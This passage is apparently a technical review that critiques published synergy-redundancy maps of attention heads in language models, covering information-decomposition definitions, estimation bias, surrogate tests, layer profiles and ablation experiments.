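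They also applied DIPHINE to recordings of breathing and heartbeat. The largest atoms were Syn→Syn and the two in which a signal predicts its own future (Un₁→Un₁ and Un₂→Un₂). Breathing and heartbeat influence each other, so part of this synergy may be real. But a large Syn→Syn value is not by itself evidence of interaction, because the independent pair also has its largest value there, along with positive values in the two self-predicting atoms.

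### What a Gaussian estimator misses

The parity pair does worse in practice than in the table, because all six correlations among its four quantities are zero and a Gaussian estimator therefore returns zero for all sixteen atoms. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues report, and that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues probably used, the parity pair, which is the standard example of synergy, would score 0 and the independent pair would score 2.

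A Gaussian estimator can still detect synergy that shows up in sums and differences. Suppose two heads share a large fluctuation that is new at every token, and a small persistent signal is added to one head and subtracted from the other:

$$a_1(t) = n(t) + s(t), \qquad a_2(t) = n(t) - s(t).$$

Either head alone reveals little about $s$, because $n$ varies much more. Subtracting one head from the other removes $n$ and leaves $2s$. If $n$ has nine times the variance of $s$, and $s$ has a coefficient of 0.866, the persistent synergy is 0.89 bits and the persistent redundancy is less than 0.01 bits. This is synergy by any reasonable definition, and the score detects it, but a pair of unrelated heads with the same coefficient would score more than twice as high.

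### Shifting one recording

Anyone with the recordings could test how much this matters. The usual method is to build *surrogate* data, which keep some properties of the original data and destroy others. The analyst would shift one head's series by, say, 30 tokens, wrap the end around to the beginning, and recompute the atoms. Each series stays nearly as predictable as before, but the two no longer line up, so the information they held jointly is lost. Pairing one head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response would do much the same, but it would preserve any trend shared by all responses.

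For the examples so far, with long enough recordings, exact mutual informations and a shift long enough for the series to forget their past, the outcome would be:

| Pair | Persistent synergy | After shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 2 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 |
| Shared fluctuation, opposite signals | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Independent | 2 | 2 |

Shifting one series removes the synergy of the two genuinely synergistic pairs but not that of the independent pair. If the surrogate scores of a language model's heads had the same pattern across the layers as the original scores, the map could be explained without any interaction between heads. If the pattern vanished, independent, predictable activity would not explain the map. The calculations above show only that such activity *can* produce a high score. We don't know how much of the published maps it accounts for, because that depends on how predictable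 the heads' norms are from token to token and how this predictability varies with depth.

The choice of surrogate matters because randomly shuffling the tokens of each series, a more common kind of null test, would destroy the predictability along with the interaction. Two independent but predictable heads would then easily score higher than their shuffled versions and seem to pass the test.

Related work already uses checks of this kind. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl in which language-model agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number, and the group's total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl also used MMI on pairs of time series, but corrected the synergy estimates for bias, ran a further null test designed to account for each series' dependence on its own past, and repeated the analysis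 with a second redundancy measure.

### Other definitions of redundancy

A different definition can avoid the problem altogether. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, start from synergy and derive redundancy from it. Each of their simplified models of the system removes the direct link between one unit's present and one unit's future and keeps everything else. They then find the blend of these models closest to the real system. The remaining gap is the persistent synergy, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another).

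In the independent pair, the first unit's present has no link to the second unit's future, so deleting that link changes nothing. One of the simplified models therefore equals the real system, and the synergy is zero. In the parity pair, deleting any link removes the whole relationship, so the synergy is the full bit. Liardi and colleagues tested binary versions of all three pairs. The identical pair had only persistent redundancy, and the parity pair had only persistent synergy. Two systems with independent units, one where each unit keeps its state and one where each flips it, had only unique information. They also built ten families of Gaussian systems, each designed to strengthen one kind of atom, and in each family the other atoms stayed near zero. Mediano also co-wrote the synergistic-core preprint, so this alternative comes from the same research group.

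The new measure has its own difficulties. In a simulated lattice of chaotic units, persistent redundancy was negative when the coupling between units was weak, so negative atoms are not peculiar to MMI. For continuous data the measure so far exists only in a Gaussian version, which would miss parity as well. (For the lattice, Liardi and colleagues sorted the values into bins and used the discrete version instead.)

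Simulations by Liardi and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the brain findings depend on MMI. They simulated brain activity on the wiring diagrams of 200 people and 114 other mammal species, and persistent synergy for the human wiring was 12.1 standard deviations above the mammalian average. Within the simulated human brain, regions with more persistent synergy had less unique information about their own futures, whereas a measure driven by self-predictability should give the opposite result. Because both results come from simulations, they support the brain findings but don't replicate them, and they aren't evidence about language models. The measure used in these simulations could also be applied to the heads' recordings, and a map that looked the same under both definitions would be much harder to dismiss.

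Liardi and colleagues also use a simpler correction, dividing each atom by the TDMI. This stopped some of their comparisons from changing direction when the total information in the simulations fell by more than half. But it wouldn't fix the MMI score. The independent pair has 2 bits of persistent synergy out of 2 and the parity pair has 1 out of 1, so both would get the maximum score.

The two-bit copy also motivates a common requirement for redundancy measures, that independent sources share no information about a target that merely records them. With three or more sources, this conflicts with another common requirement, that no part of the decomposition is negative. For example, the sources could be two fair coin tosses and their exclusive-or, with all three together as the target. Any two sources are independent, so by the first requirement no two share any information about the target.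 Each source provides 1 bit, which makes 3 bits in all. But the target contains only 2 bits, because the two tosses determine the exclusive-or, so the remaining parts must add up to −1 bit.

### Short recordings

Even with a perfect definition, the atoms have to be estimated from finite recordings. An estimate of mutual information from correlations can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, any error makes the estimate too high. For unrelated Gaussian series with 99 transitions and no predictability, the estimate averages about 0.007 bits between two series and about 0.03 bits between two pairs of series. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove this bias.

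The upward error grows when series are predictable, because neighbouring values then repeat much of the same information. For two unrelated series with a coefficient of 0.866, 99 transitions estimate the correlation between them only about as precisely as 14 independent observations would, and the false information rises to roughly 0.05 bits. Heads with different predictability therefore have different biases, which can affect their ranking in a way that an equal error on every head would not. The shifted surrogates would help with this too, since they have much the same bias as the originals.

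Estimating from a single response also assumes that the statistics of the heads' activity stay the same throughout. A model's answer may open by restating the question and end with a list, and heads would look correlated merely because their average activity changed between the two.

DIPHINE removes one of the assumptions, that the data are Gaussian. It trains a single neural network on four quantities, the values of the two units now and at the next step, hiding different ones in turn, and uses it to estimate all nine mutual informations. In principle it can detect parity. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also distorted their Gaussian test data in ways that leave the true atoms unchanged. Stretching the extreme values had little effect on accuracy. Squeezing all values into a fixed range increased the errors but left the overall pattern of atoms intact.

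The method is hard to apply to language models because it needs a lot of data and computing. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tried sample sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 time points, and accuracy improved most between 1,000 and 10,000. A 100-token response provides far fewer, and pooling all 60 prompts would give just under 6,000 transitions. The method also trains a new network for every pair of heads, or 36,856 networks for a model with 272 heads. It would be more practical for checking a sample of pairs than for mapping a whole model.

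For their brain simulations, Liardi and colleagues used a compromise that takes less computation. They converted each series to a bell-curve shape by rank before applying the Gaussian formulas. This handles lopsided data, which norms may well be because they cannot fall below zero, but it still misses parity.

### Norms in place of vectors

Discarding the direction of a head's output can raise the measured synergy as well as lower it, so the measured values are not a lower bound. Discarding direction can't raise any of the nine mutual informations, because a norm can't carry more information than the vector it comes from. But the atoms are differences between mutual informations, and a difference can grow when both numbers shrink.

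Suppose one head's vector contains a persistent signal in one direction and a passing fluctuation in another. An observer could read the signal directly from the vector, but the norm mixes it with the fluctuation. If a second head's norm follows the same fluctuation, recovering the signal from the norms requires both heads, so the calculation labels the signal as synergistic even though the first head's vector contains all of it. The score can also miss synergy. If two heads always produce outputs of constant length and jointly encode a persistent parity in their directions, their norms never vary and their score is zero.

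Using the vectors themselves would avoid both errors but make estimation harder. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested units with up to ten dimensions each, and the average error divided by the mutual information rose from under 0.02 at three dimensions to between 0.06 and 0.08 at ten. A head's output often has 128 dimensions, so an analyst would have to choose a few directions to keep, and the score would depend on that choice.

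### Groups of more than two

Scoring only pairs has a similar drawback, since it misses synergy that appears only in larger groups. If three heads take random values but the parity of all three persists, any two of them look like unrelated noise. All three pairwise scores are zero, and a ranking by synergy would put these heads at the bottom. Riedl and Rosas therefore describe the synergistic core as a finding about the density of pairwise interactions, not about synergy of every order. They list several ways to go beyond pairs, such as decomposing all groups of three and combining the results, which for 272 heads means about 3.3 million groups.

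Another option is to give up the full decomposition and compute a summary from entropies alone, with no need for a redundancy rule. The best known is the O-information. For $n$ variables it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\big],$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the variables except $X_i$. A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative value means the reverse. *Shannon invariants* are a broader group of such summaries. One of them adds up what each source provides about the target alone and divides by what all the sources provide together. The result is the average number of single sources from which each bit is available.

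Binary versions of the three pairs show how these summaries compare with the two definitions of persistent synergy. The O-information is calculated from four variables, the present and next values of each unit. For the average number of sources, the target is the pair's next state.

| | Identical | Parity | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent synergy, MMI (bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistent synergy, Liardi and colleagues (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
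| O-information (bits) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average number of sources per bit | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both summaries correctly place the independent pair midway between the other two, but they give only the net balance of redundancy and synergy. The two-bit system in the previous section, with one persistent shared bit and one persistent exclusive-or, has an O-information of 0 and an average of 1, the same as the independent pair. MMI correctly assigns that system 1 bit of each.

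The O-information of a whole model is also hard to estimate. Riedl and Rosas point out that the estimates have their own biases, and a single 100-token response is too short even for a Gaussian version, because 100 time points can't determine the correlations among 272 heads. But for pairs of heads, both summaries can be computed from the recordings and correlations that the Gaussian version of the score already uses.

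## Where synergy and redundancy are reported to sit

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the heads' synergy-redundancy ranks within each layer for models from three open families, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In each, the average rank was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, showed a similar pattern with experts as the units instead of heads. The team calls the middle layers the *synergistic core* and the remaining ones the *redundant periphery*.

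### The profile across layers

These two names describe one finding. The scores in a model sum to zero, so high scores in the middle layers imply low scores in the outer layers, however much synergy the outer layers have.

To show models of different sizes on one plot, the team rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1 and stretched each profile so that its lowest-scoring layer sits at 0 and its highest-scoring layer at 1. This stretching hides how large the differences are. In a model with 34 layers of eight heads, if each head's two ranks were unrelated to each other and to depth, the highest- and lowest-scoring layers would typically be about 160 places apart by chance, on a scale from −271 to +271. The stretched plot would still run from 0 to 1. The evidence for a core is therefore the smoothness of the curve and its recurrence across models, not its height on the plot.

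Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the curve fits other researchers' findings about what layers do at different depths. Early layers assemble word pieces into words, middle layers do more abstract work, and late layers turn the result into a choice of token. Features that respond to the same concept in several languages are also most common in the middle layers. This agreement makes the curve plausible, but any property connected with the abstract stage would also peak in the middle layers.

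### Pythia-1B during training

The inverted U developed during the training of Pythia-1B, whose developers published checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at many points in training. At the first checkpoints the profile looked random, and the curve then emerged gradually and settled into its final shape. Every checkpoint has the same design, so a curve that came from the design alone should have been present from the start.

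This rules out the idea that the architecture and scoring method alone produce an inverted U. It doesn't show that the model has learned to integrate information, because training changes many other things about the heads.

One property that can raise the score without any interaction between heads is how predictable their activity is. In an untrained transformer, the attention weights are usually close to uniform, so a head's output is close to an average over all the tokens so far. Adding a fiftieth token changes that average by only about a fiftieth, so the norm of the output should drift slowly in every layer. Training makes heads selective, and some become much more erratic than others. Differences in predictability between layers would therefore also be small at first and grow during training. Plotting each layer's predictability at each checkpoint would show whether it follows the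 same curve as the score.

The text probably also changes between checkpoints. If the team followed its usual procedure, each checkpoint generated its own 100-token responses, and a barely trained model generates gibberish. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed text would separate changes in the network from changes in its input.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the synergistic core "may be a marker of learned competence or intelligence". They had predicted that it would strengthen as performance improved, but they compare it only with training progress, not with test scores. In a single model, almost anything that develops steadily during training would correlate with competence. They also predict that the human brain's synergistic core is acquired rather than innate, but this would need separate evidence from developing brains.

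### Efficiency and modularity

The pairwise scores also define two networks with the heads as nodes. One network weights the link between two heads by their persistent synergy, and the other by their persistent redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the networks on two standard statistics.

*Global efficiency* measures how short the paths between nodes are:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}},$$

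where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between heads $i$ and $j$. A strong link counts as a short one, for example by taking 1 divided by the weight as its length. *Modularity* measures how far a network splits into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link, $k_i$ is the total weight of head $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total weight in the network. The last factor is 1 if both heads belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets compares each link's weight with the weight expected by chance if every head kept its total weight.

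In every model, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and lower modularity than the redundancy network. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain. The preprint attributes these properties to the synergistic and redundant "cores", although both networks contain all the heads.

Four heads are enough to produce this contrast with no joint information at all. Suppose heads A and B always have the same activity, so do C and D, and the two pairs are independent of each other. If each head provides 1 bit about its own next value, A–B and C–D are identical pairs, with 1 bit of redundancy each, and the other four are independent pairs, to which MMI gives 2 bits of synergy each. The two networks then have these statistics:

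| | Synergy network | Redundancy network |
|---|---|---|
| Links | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D (2 bits each) | A–B, C–D (1 bit each) |
| Global efficiency | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Modularity of the best split | 0 | 0.5 |

Part of the gap in efficiency comes from the synergy network's larger weights, since doubling every weight doubles the efficiency. But when each network is rescaled so that its strongest link is 1, the synergy network still has an efficiency of 0.83, compared with 0.33 for the redundancy network. The remaining gap arises because redundancy requires heads to resemble each other, and similar heads form clusters. The MMI score assigns synergy to any two predictable heads that don't resemble each other, so synergy links spread across the whole network.

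The real networks may contain more than this. The match with the brain can't establish whether they do, because the brain study used the same two atoms and could show the same effect.

### Maps from a second group

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported an inverted U from a different set of prompts in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, the first version of the preprint they later revised as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. In that version, they described "a clear boundary" between three groups of layers in Qwen3-8B (0 to 10, 11 to 23 and 24 to 34), with the synergistic heads concentrated in the middle group.

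The revision covers five models, and their maps are less uniform. It also reports the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it writes to. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already there, a value near zero means it adds something new, and a negative value means it partly cancels what is there.

| Model | Where heads with high synergy relative to redundancy concentrate | Cosine similarity in the middle layers |
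|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers | Weak, sometimes negative |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers | Near zero or negative |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad band from early to middle layers | Weaker than in the early layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middle layers, alternating with redundant heads | Clearly negative |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad and noisy interior region | Fluctuating |

Zhang and colleagues say the peak comes early in Qwen3-4B because a smaller model has fewer layers and must start transforming its input sooner. They attribute the broad band in Qwen3-14B to its greater depth. But Qwen3-14B has only 40 layers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36, so depth can't explain why those two differ.

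Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues count a model as fitting the pattern if its synergistic heads concentrate anywhere away from the outermost layers, and all five models meet this criterion. It is easy to meet by chance. If "outermost" means the first and last tenth of the layers, a randomly placed peak would meet it 80% of the time, and five random peaks would all meet it about one time in three. They also make the more specific claim that synergy rises and falls smoothly around the middle layers, which Qwen3-8B fits much better than Llama or Gemma do.

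It isn't clear why two such similar methods give different shapes for the same model families. The prompts, answer lengths, scoring rules and model sizes all differ. Applying both scoring rules to the same set of recordings would be an easy way to start narrowing down the cause.

### When feed-forward networks are the units

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out feed-forward networks, which they list as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues scored these networks by treating each layer as one unit and using the norm of its feed-forward output as its activity. They then repeated the analysis with the norm of the layer's combined attention and feed-forward output.

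In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward profile changes gradually, with stronger redundancy in the early layers and a synergy signal that grows towards the middle layers without a sharp peak. In Qwen3-14B, the signal spreads over a wide range of layers, and in Llama and Gemma it rises and falls from layer to layer. The combined outputs usually give a clearer peak in the middle, though Gemma's remains rough.

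Zhang and colleagues interpret the clearer peak as a sign of cooperation, in which attention selects information and the feed-forward network transforms it. A less interesting explanation is that the heads already have a peak in the middle layers, which remains when their output is added to the feed-forward output. Measuring each layer's attention output alone would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues recorded only single heads, feed-forward outputs and combined outputs. Either way, a map of the heads doesn't represent the whole model, because the feed-forward networks in the same layers give a different map.

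### Evidence from representations

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the middle layers with methods that don't use the synergy score. These methods use the full vectors, so they keep information that is lost when only the norms are kept.

One of them estimates the *intrinsic dimension* of the residual stream, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby vectors differ. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space. The estimator uses the fact that in $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$. If $r_j(i)$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate $\hat{d}$ satisfies

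$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,\,j}\;\ln\frac{r_{20}(i)}{r_j(i)},$$

where the mean runs over all the vectors and the 19 nearest neighbours of each. The vectors came from 50 GSM8K questions, with up to 30 generated tokens each. The dimension was lowest in an interior region, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as compression.

Two further tests used artificial sequences built from abstract patterns. The pattern ABBA, for example, becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another that shares no words with the first. The first test used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among one set of vectors match those among another. CKA between the vocabularies was higher in the interior layers, so the way these layers arrange the sequences depends less on the particular words.

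Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layers represent the rule. But three of the six patterns in this test have three words and the other three have four, so a layer that encoded only sequence length would also produce some alignment between vocabularies.

The other test avoids this problem by using six patterns of four words each. The model sees two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. For each layer, the researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the pattern from what the layer adds to the residual stream. They train it on one vocabulary and test it on another, so it can't succeed by recognising words. As a control, they train a second probe to identify the last visible word. The first probe does best in the interior layers, and the second does not show the same rise there.

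The right baseline for a claim about rules is 50% accuracy, not the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six patterns. The three visible words of the last sequence already narrow the choice to two patterns. (If they are A, B and A, for instance, the pattern is either ABAA or ABAB.) The probe could therefore reach 50% on a layer that tracked only the repetitions in those three words and didn't use the examples. Only accuracy above 50% shows that a layer has combined the incomplete sequence with the earlier ones.

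With that caveat, the probes are good evidence that the interior layers contain more word-independent information than the outer ones. They provide little evidence about synergy, because they apply to whole layers and don't test whether the high-scoring heads supply the rule information. In Llama, synergistic and redundant heads alternate through the middle layers, yet Zhang and colleagues report much the same interior peak in rule information as in the Qwen models. If synergy and rule information were closely linked, we would expect rule information to alternate too. Probing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would test the link directly.

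### Claims that the revision dropped

The first version drew much larger conclusions from the maps, calling the synergistic heads "the physical entity of abstract reasoning" and describing language models as a "brain-like intelligence". Parts of its abstract match that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues almost word for word, so its support for the brain parallel was not very independent.

It also reported a "physical phase transition" as tasks became harder. On ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together in a plot of their functions, while on the harder ARC Challenge they formed two separate clusters. Comparing two difficulty levels can show a difference, but it can't locate the threshold that a phase transition would need. The first version attributed the difference to the model saving energy on easy tasks, but a standard transformer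 runs every layer for every token, however hard the question is, so it has no obvious way to do this.

In the revision, Zhang and colleagues call their claims "purely computational" and say they don't argue that language models and brains are biologically equivalent. They have renamed the "abstract" and "memory" scores "composition" and "preservation" scores, and their conclusion mentions neither energy nor phase transitions. They have also moved the network statistics to an appendix, saying that the results depend on how one builds and displays the graphs. Their remaining claim is that the interior layers transform information while the outer layers mostly preserve and route it. The case for a brain-like organisation in language models therefore rests mainly on the preprint by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues.

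### Other quantities called synergy

Three other papers use the same terms for different quantities. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats the heads of a layer as players in a cooperative game. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the heads of models that process both images and text. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies PID to the written steps of a model's reasoning.

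| Study | Sources | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Two units' activity at one token | The same units' activity at the next token | Persistent synergy |
| Bouchaffra | Two or three heads in one layer | None | Joint entropies |
| Qin and colleagues | Image tokens and text tokens | The output of one head | Similarity of outputs after masking |
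| Halder and colleagues | Earlier reasoning steps and the current step | The final answer | PID |

Bouchaffra's study is the closest to the maps because its units are also attention heads. Every three-head term it computed for GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama was negative, which he interprets as redundancy. This seems to contradict the maps, but the study only covers heads within a single layer, and for GPT-2 and BERT that is the first layer, where the maps also show redundancy. The study also has no target, so it measures how alike the heads are at one moment, not what they jointly predict.

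There is a more basic problem with the sample size. Bouchaffra recorded 500 examples and reduced each head's behaviour on an example to a symbol, the sequence of positions that received the most attention. For three heads, the term is

$$\Delta_{123} = -(H_1+H_2+H_3) + (H_{12}+H_{13}+H_{23}) - H_{123},$$

where $H_{12}$, for example, is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2. If a head produces a different symbol for every example, its estimated entropy is $\ln 500$, or 6.215 in natural units, which is the most that 500 examples can give. The joint entropies can't go any higher. The estimated mutual information of two such heads is then $6.215 + 6.215 - 6.215 = 6.215$, even if they have nothing to do with each other, and the three-head term is −6.215.

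In BERT, nearly all pairs of heads have a mutual information of 6.215. The GPT-2 results fit the same explanation. One GPT-2 head has a lower entropy than the others. If all the joint entropies are at the ceiling, that head's mutual information with every other head should equal its entropy, and the three-head term should equal the negative of its entropy. The lowest pair values are about 5.4, and the term for the three heads that include this one is −5.403. Too few examples would be expected to produce these negative terms, so they are not evidence against a synergistic core.

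For TinyLlama, Bouchaffra also mapped an importance score, the sum of a head's entropy and half its mutual information with the other heads in its layer. The highest-scoring heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. This score rises with shared information, yet it also peaks in the middle layers, although the sampling problem may affect this map too.

Qin and colleagues define synergy within a single head. They compare the head's output on the real input with its outputs when noise replaces the image, the text or both, and calculate how much the output depends on the image and how much on the text. If one clearly dominates, they classify the head as a visual or language head. They exclude heads with little effect and call the rest "synergy heads".

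A head can belong to this last group without any synergy. Suppose a head adds an image vector and a text vector of equal length at right angles to each other, and noise replaces one or both with unrelated vectors. On Qin and colleagues' similarity scale, the output's similarity to the original is 0.75 when one input is noise and 0.5 when both are. Their formulas then give 0.25 for the image, 0.25 for the text and 0 for synergy, yet the head would normally count as a synergy head because neither input dominates. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their synergy term "is not the true synergy measure", and they sort heads mainly by the other two terms. Their main finding is that models describe things that aren't in the image when the balance between image and text shifts in these heads. This finding concerns mixed inputs and can't be compared with the maps.

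The paper by Halder and colleagues uses PID in the strict sense, but its sources are pieces of text and it scores no heads or layers. It follows a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014, which starts from unique information:

$$\mathrm{Uni}(A : X \mid Y) = \min_{Q}\, I_Q(A; X \mid Y).$$

The minimum is taken over all joint distributions $Q$ that leave the relation between each source and the target unchanged. Under this definition, the two-bit copy problem has no redundancy, so the measure avoids the flaw that inflates the MMI score. Halder and colleagues use it to mark a reasoning step as repetitive if the step's information about the answer is mostly redundant with the steps before it. On a set of annotated examples, this method was over 10 points more accurate at identifying redundant steps than methods based on text similarity or information gain.

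Their target is the final answer, which a reader cares about. The target in the head maps is a pair of norms one token later, so two heads could score highly without carrying any information about the answer, or score zero even though they jointly determine it.

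## What removing synergistic or redundant units should do

The ablation experiments are based on the prediction that removing synergistic heads should do more damage than removing redundant ones. As Riedl and Rosas explain in general terms, redundant information is robust because several units have it, whereas synergistic information is fragile because it "can be disrupted by the failure of even a single element".

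The PID equations give the prediction an exact form. An observer who loses the first of two sources still has $I(X_2;Y)$, so the loss is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = U_1 + S.$$

An observer who loses one of the two sources loses all of the synergy and none of the redundancy. But if the observer loses both sources, the total loss is $R + U_1 + U_2 + S$, and a bit of redundancy adds as much to it as a bit of synergy.

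The equation describes an observer who has lost one source and makes the best possible use of the other. In a language model, however, experimenters usually ablate many heads, and the remaining layers process the altered inputs just as they would normal ones. The published synergy score also measures information about the heads' own next activity, so it has implications for the model's output only if that output depends on the same information.

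### One copy and every copy

Suppose 100 heads form 50 pairs, and each pair carries one bit that the model needs. In one version of the model, both heads of a pair hold a copy of the bit, and either copy is enough. In another, the bit is the exclusive-or of the two heads' values. If ten heads are removed at random, the model with copies loses about half a bit on average, because both members of a pair are rarely among the ten. The exclusive-or model loses about 9.5 bits on average. The fragility prediction looks strongest in a case like this, where one model loses about twenty times as much as the other.

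Removing heads in order of their score gives a different result. Two copies have identical activity and therefore identical scores, so a ranked ablation removes them one after the other. Removing the top ten heads in the redundancy ranking takes out five complete pairs, and the model loses five bits. If ten exclusive-or heads are removed instead, it loses between five and ten bits, depending on how often the ranking places partners together. The loss from removing exclusive-or heads is now at most twice the loss from removing copies, and the two could be equal.

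The more heads carry copies of the same information, the more of them must be removed before the model loses it. If ten heads all carry the same bit, the model loses only that bit when all ten are removed. A ranked ablation of redundant heads can therefore look harmless or destructive, depending on how many copies there are and how many it removes. The prediction is much firmer for single units than for groups.

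### AND and OR

Even for single units, the information an experimenter observes doesn't determine what an ablation will do. Two logic gates whose inputs are independent fair coin tosses show this. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

The AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its output has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the output must be 0, and if that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each case occurs half the time, so knowing one input leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. Each input alone therefore provides 0.311 bits about the output, and both together provide all 0.811. MMI sets the redundancy to 0.311 bits, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. The OR gate gives the same values, with 0 and 1 swapped in the reasoning.

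Now ablate the inputs by setting them to zero:

| Inputs | AND | AND, first input zeroed | AND, both zeroed | OR | OR, first input zeroed | OR, both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Chance that the output changes** | | 0.25 | 0.25 | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Zeroing one input changes the output with probability 0.25 in both the AND gate and the OR gate. Zeroing both inputs changes it with probability 0.25 for AND but 0.75 for OR. Group ablation can therefore do three times as much damage to one system as to another with exactly the same redundancy and synergy.

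Part of the difference comes from the choice of zero, which an AND gate usually outputs and an OR gate usually doesn't. Replacing the inputs with fresh coin tosses would make the two gates respond alike. In other cases, the difference remains whatever the replacement value. Suppose two heads always carry the same bit, and the later layers of one model read only the first head while those of a second model read only the second head. Recordings from the two models are identical, with one bit of redundancy in each, but removing the first head ruins the first model and doesn't affect the second.

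### The same measurement under opposite names

One response is to stop inferring the effects of ablation from recordings and to define synergy by ablation in the first place. The experimenter removes each unit alone, then both together, and compares the joint damage with the sum:

$$E = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the damage from removing each unit and $D_{12}$ is the damage from removing both. If the units contribute independently, $E$ is zero. Researchers disagree about what to call the other two cases.

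Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, call a positive $E$ synergy and a negative one redundancy. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the opposite labels. Both conventions come from the idea that a synergistic whole exceeds the sum of its parts, but Shreyas and colleagues add up the damage from removing units, while Aghilar and colleagues add up the gains from restoring them. If both use the same four measurements (with neither unit present, each alone, and both together), the joint gain is greater than the sum of the separate gains exactly when the joint damage is less than the sum of the separate damages.

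Small systems show which convention agrees with information theory. In this table, damage is the probability that the output changes when the inputs are set to zero. In the relay, the first unit passes its bit to the second, and the output depends only on the second.

| System | Redundancy, synergy (bits) | Remove $X_1$ | Remove $X_2$ | Remove both | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
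| Two copies, either sufficient | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Relay | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| AND | 0.311, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.311, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

When two units can stand in for each other, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For exclusive-or and for interchangeable copies, the labels used by Aghilar and colleagues match the decomposition, and those used by Shreyas and colleagues reverse it. Neither pattern holds for a relay, because its recordings look like those of two copies while its ablations look like those of exclusive-or. Relays are not unusual in a transformer, since each layer works on what earlier layers have written.

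The relay matters for the clearest result from Shreyas and colleagues, who studied six language models with extra medical training. In each, they ablated attention heads, then a set of feed-forward neurons that the model relied on to answer medical exam questions, then both. They measured damage as the fall in the margin between the correct option's *logit* and that of the strongest wrong option. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.) In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads reduced the margin by 5.56 and removing the neurons reduced it by 2.07, but removing both reduced it by only 5.82, less than the 7.63 expected from adding the separate reductions.

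Shreyas and colleagues interpret the shortfall as redundancy between the two pathways. It would also arise if the neurons process the heads' output, because ablating the heads would then remove most of the neurons' input. Recording the neurons during the head ablation would show whether that input had disappeared. Each value was measured only once, and Shreyas and colleagues decline to interpret the smaller interactions in the other five models.

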